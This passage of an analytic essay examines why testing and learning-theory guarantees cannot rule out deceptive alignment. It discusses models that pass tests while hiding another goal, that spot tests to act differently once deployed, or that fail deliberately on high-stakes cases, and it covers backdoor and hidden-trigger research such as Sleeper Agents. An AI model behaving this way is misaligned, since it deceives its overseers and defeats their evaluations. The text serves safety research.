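*Deceptive alignment* is the hypothetical case of a model that behaves as its developers want during training because this serves some other goal, which it pursues after deployment. Because of this possibility, Aaronson describes alignment as a problem of out-of-distribution generalization in *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk for a UK AISI workshop. He presumes that any model a reputable company releases will have claimed to have good intentions in testing. This leaves open whether the model will act on them afterwards or claimed to have them only because it recognized a test.

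The rules "behave well" and "behave well while being tested" agree on all the training and test data, so those data cannot tell them apart. Logically, this is the same problem as x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, with x₂ now indicating whether the model is deployed.

A deceptive model differs from the example of photographs with a red corner pixel in two ways. First, a model that has another goal and understands its situation would have a reason to pass its tests, whereas nothing in particular would push a network to reverse its answers at a yellow pixel. The deceptive rule therefore deserves more attention than an arbitrary switch, although this does not establish how often training produces it. Second, a deceptive model has to distinguish testing from use. Testers can remove some cues by making tests realistic, but others are hard to imitate safely, such as control over real money or a task that runs for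 months.

UK AISI says that deceptive goals "probably require both length generalisation and out-of-context generalisation". Out-of-context generalization means applying facts from the training data that do not appear in the prompt. For example, a model that has read about its developers' testing methods might use that knowledge to recognize a test. UK AISI does not explain why length generalization matters, but a plausible reason is that a model carrying out a deceptive plan must keep track of its goal, and conceal it, over longer stretches than any in its training.

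PAC guarantees don't cover length generalization, so they don't ensure that a model will behave well on tasks longer than those in training, or that it could carry out a deceptive plan of that length. A model whose abilities break down on long tasks would be bad at scheming, but it could still do damage by mistake.

Researchers have also deliberately trained models to behave deceptively. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) presents its results as an existence proof that such behaviour might be hard to remove, not as evidence that it must be.

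### Failures that fall where they do most harm

Even when the training and deployment distributions match, a PAC guarantee limits only the total probability of the inputs on which a model fails, not which inputs those are. UK AISI's alignment team raised this problem in its May 2025 research agenda. Learning theory usually guarantees success in a fraction 1 − ε of cases and treats the failures as random, but in the worst case for safety, an advanced model could strategically control them.

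Suppose a model has an error ε of one in a million on D and people use it 10 million times a day, so it fails about ten times a day. Suppose also that one use in 10,000 is high-stakes, meaning that a single failure could do great harm. If failures are unrelated to the stakes, we expect about 0.37 high-stakes failures a year. If the model fails only in high-stakes uses, it fails in 1 percent of them, or about 3,650 times a year. The error on D is the same in both cases, so the model meets the same PAC guarantee.

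An attacker who keeps submitting an input on which the model fails changes the distribution, so the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee still applies to a model that fails selectively on important cases, because those failures don't change the distribution.

Ruling out the worst case by keeping the chance of any failure in a year below about 1 percent would require an ε below 2.7 in a trillion. Confirming that with 95 percent confidence would take about 1.1 trillion tests without a failure. About 110 million tests would be enough if testers examined only high-stakes uses and the model could not distinguish the tests from real use.

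UK AISI's team suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single response decides the outcome. This works well if failures are independent, but less well against a model that detects an important case, because all its responses to that case may be wrong in the same way.

### Training on deployment data

Developers can reduce the mismatch by continuing to train the model on the inputs it receives in use, known as *online training*. An overseer or a reward model (a program that scores outputs) assesses the model's behaviour, and the developers use these assessments to update the weights. The training distribution then follows the distribution in use, including any shift towards longer tasks.

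As UK AISI points out, online training gives only an average-case bound on *regret*, which is the model's total loss minus that of the best rule in its class. In a typical bound, regret grows with the square root of the number of uses, T. If each error adds 1 to the loss and the best rule makes no errors, a bound of √T allows 1,000 errors in the first million uses and 10,000 in the first 100 million. The allowed average error rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, but any one of those errors could be catastrophic.

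The correction also comes after the mistake, so UK AISI asks whether similar methods could work on candidate actions before the model carries them out. It also wants an algorithm whose average regret tends to zero even when some actions are irreversible and the true environment lies outside the hypothesis class. It suggests guessing a password as a test case.

Online training also requires correct scores. People cannot reliably judge an AI system's behaviour in every situation, and a model trained on mistaken approval learns to win approval.

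### Searching for inputs that trigger bad behaviour

Developers could instead look for dangerous inputs before release. UK AISI calls this problem *eliciting bad contexts* and asks whether a trained model contains enough information to construct situations in which it would behave maliciously. Developers could add those situations to the training data, which would then more closely match the inputs the model receives in use.

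An unsuccessful search for a fault proves little unless the search was complete. Aaronson notes that deciding whether any input makes a given network output 1 is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Cryptography may also make some triggers practically impossible to find. Aaronson describes a hypothetical model with a secret shutdown command that no program could find in any realistic time, even with full access to the weights. A 2022 paper argued that such concealment is provably possible for certain kinds of model under standard cryptographic assumptions, but Aaronson reports that other researchers have since found technical issues with it.

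These are worst cases, and a trained network may be easier to analyse. Paul Christiano's *no-coincidence conjecture* concerns networks that take 2n bits and return n numbers. Call an input bad if all n numbers are negative. If each number is independently as likely to be positive as negative, a random network with n = 20 has about a million bad inputs out of 1.1 trillion. Having none would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something about the network's structure explained it. Christiano conjectures that for every network with no bad inputs, there is a short argument, quickly checkable by computer, that distinguishes it from a random one with, say, 99 percent confidence. If something similar held for trained models, developers might be able to certify good behaviour without trying every input. Aaronson is sceptical and suspects that a network could lack bad inputs for reasons nobody can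 understand.

A reliable lie detector would make the search easier, but a detector that learns from examples has its own generalization problem. Researchers at Anthropic elicited lies from open-weight models in 12 settings and trained the same models to report whether they had lied. They measured accuracy as the probability that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Testing the detector only on familiar kinds of lie would have greatly overstated its accuracy on new ones.

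### Studying what training favours

If the data do not determine the rule, developers need to know which rules training tends to produce. UK AISI's agenda calls for research on which optimizers and architectures favour helpful over deceptive behaviour, and on how much harmful behaviour on new inputs depends on the random starting weights. The addition experiments with repeated runs examined a similar question for long sums. The agenda also calls for a measurable sign that a model is concealing a goal, and for theories that predict failures on unfamiliar inputs, since most current explanations come after the failure.

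Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that developers cannot do without this kind of research, because two networks can perform equally well in training and generalize differently. They add that training may produce the wrong rule even when the data favour the right one. Their argument comes from *singular learning theory*, which studies how Bayesian learners choose between regions of weight settings. Let n be the number of training examples. Suppose that a misaligned solution has a loss higher by a per example than the aligned one, but a complexity score lower by b. Ignoring smaller terms, the learner considers the misaligned solution more probable as long as

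n / ln n < b / a.

With a = 0.001 and b = 100, this holds up to about 1.4 million examples. With more data, the aligned solution becomes more probable.

Gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner, so the formula is at best a rough guide to real training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small transformers first approached a simple solution and then moved to a more complex one, as the formula suggests. The simple solution generalized, while the complex one memorized the data. Whether a preference for simplicity helps or harms alignment therefore depends on which solution is simpler, and nobody has measured that for human values.

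### How much the lack of a proof matters

The lack of a guarantee is not evidence that a model will misbehave. Aaronson and colleagues take it for granted that learners often succeed on new distributions, and they proved their theorem about few relevant features to help explain why. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* acknowledges that medicine, chemistry and software development all rely on testing. Testing works well for questions such as whether a program transcribes speech correctly or uses toxic language.

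Requiring proof would also rule out too much. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a record of solved problems gives no reason by itself to prefer any answer to the next one, because every possible continuation fits the record. The same is true when people predict that a new model will behave well because earlier models did after release, or that the sun will rise tomorrow because it always has. Both predictions depend on an assumption about how the future resembles the past, and that assumption may be very reasonable.

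Developers can also weaken the required assumption by training on tasks similar to those the model will do in use. If a model followed instructions throughout training on year-long research tasks, similar tasks in use would be only a small shift. Someone who predicts failure on those tasks needs a specific reason, such as that the model behaves well only when it detects that it is being trained. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton puts the chance of deceptive alignment in transformative AI below 1 percent unless something unusual encourages it. Other researchers consider it much more likely. PAC theory cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides make claims about inductive bias.

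Still, the comparison with ordinary engineering is limited, because a capable model might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Engineers don't have this problem with a steel beam, which carries the same load whether or not anyone is measuring it.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that experiment alone has brought machine learning to its present state and may be enough for alignment too. They reply that engineers first built steam engines by trial and error, but as pressures and temperatures rose, fatal accidents led to government investigations, and safe operation came to require thermodynamics. The example supports developing theory before AI systems move far beyond tested conditions. It is weaker evidence that experiments will fail for AI, since engineers also learned much from engines that exploded.

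UK AISI's alignment team wants to combine the two approaches. It thinks experiments on current models may not be enough to ensure sufficient safety, and full formal verification may be too hard. It therefore aims for *asymptotic guarantees*, proofs that a training process with enough resources will produce a system that meets a given specification. Developers would combine these proofs with evidence that actual training comes close enough to the ideal process. The team said in 2025 that it was still far from being able to base a safety case on such guarantees.
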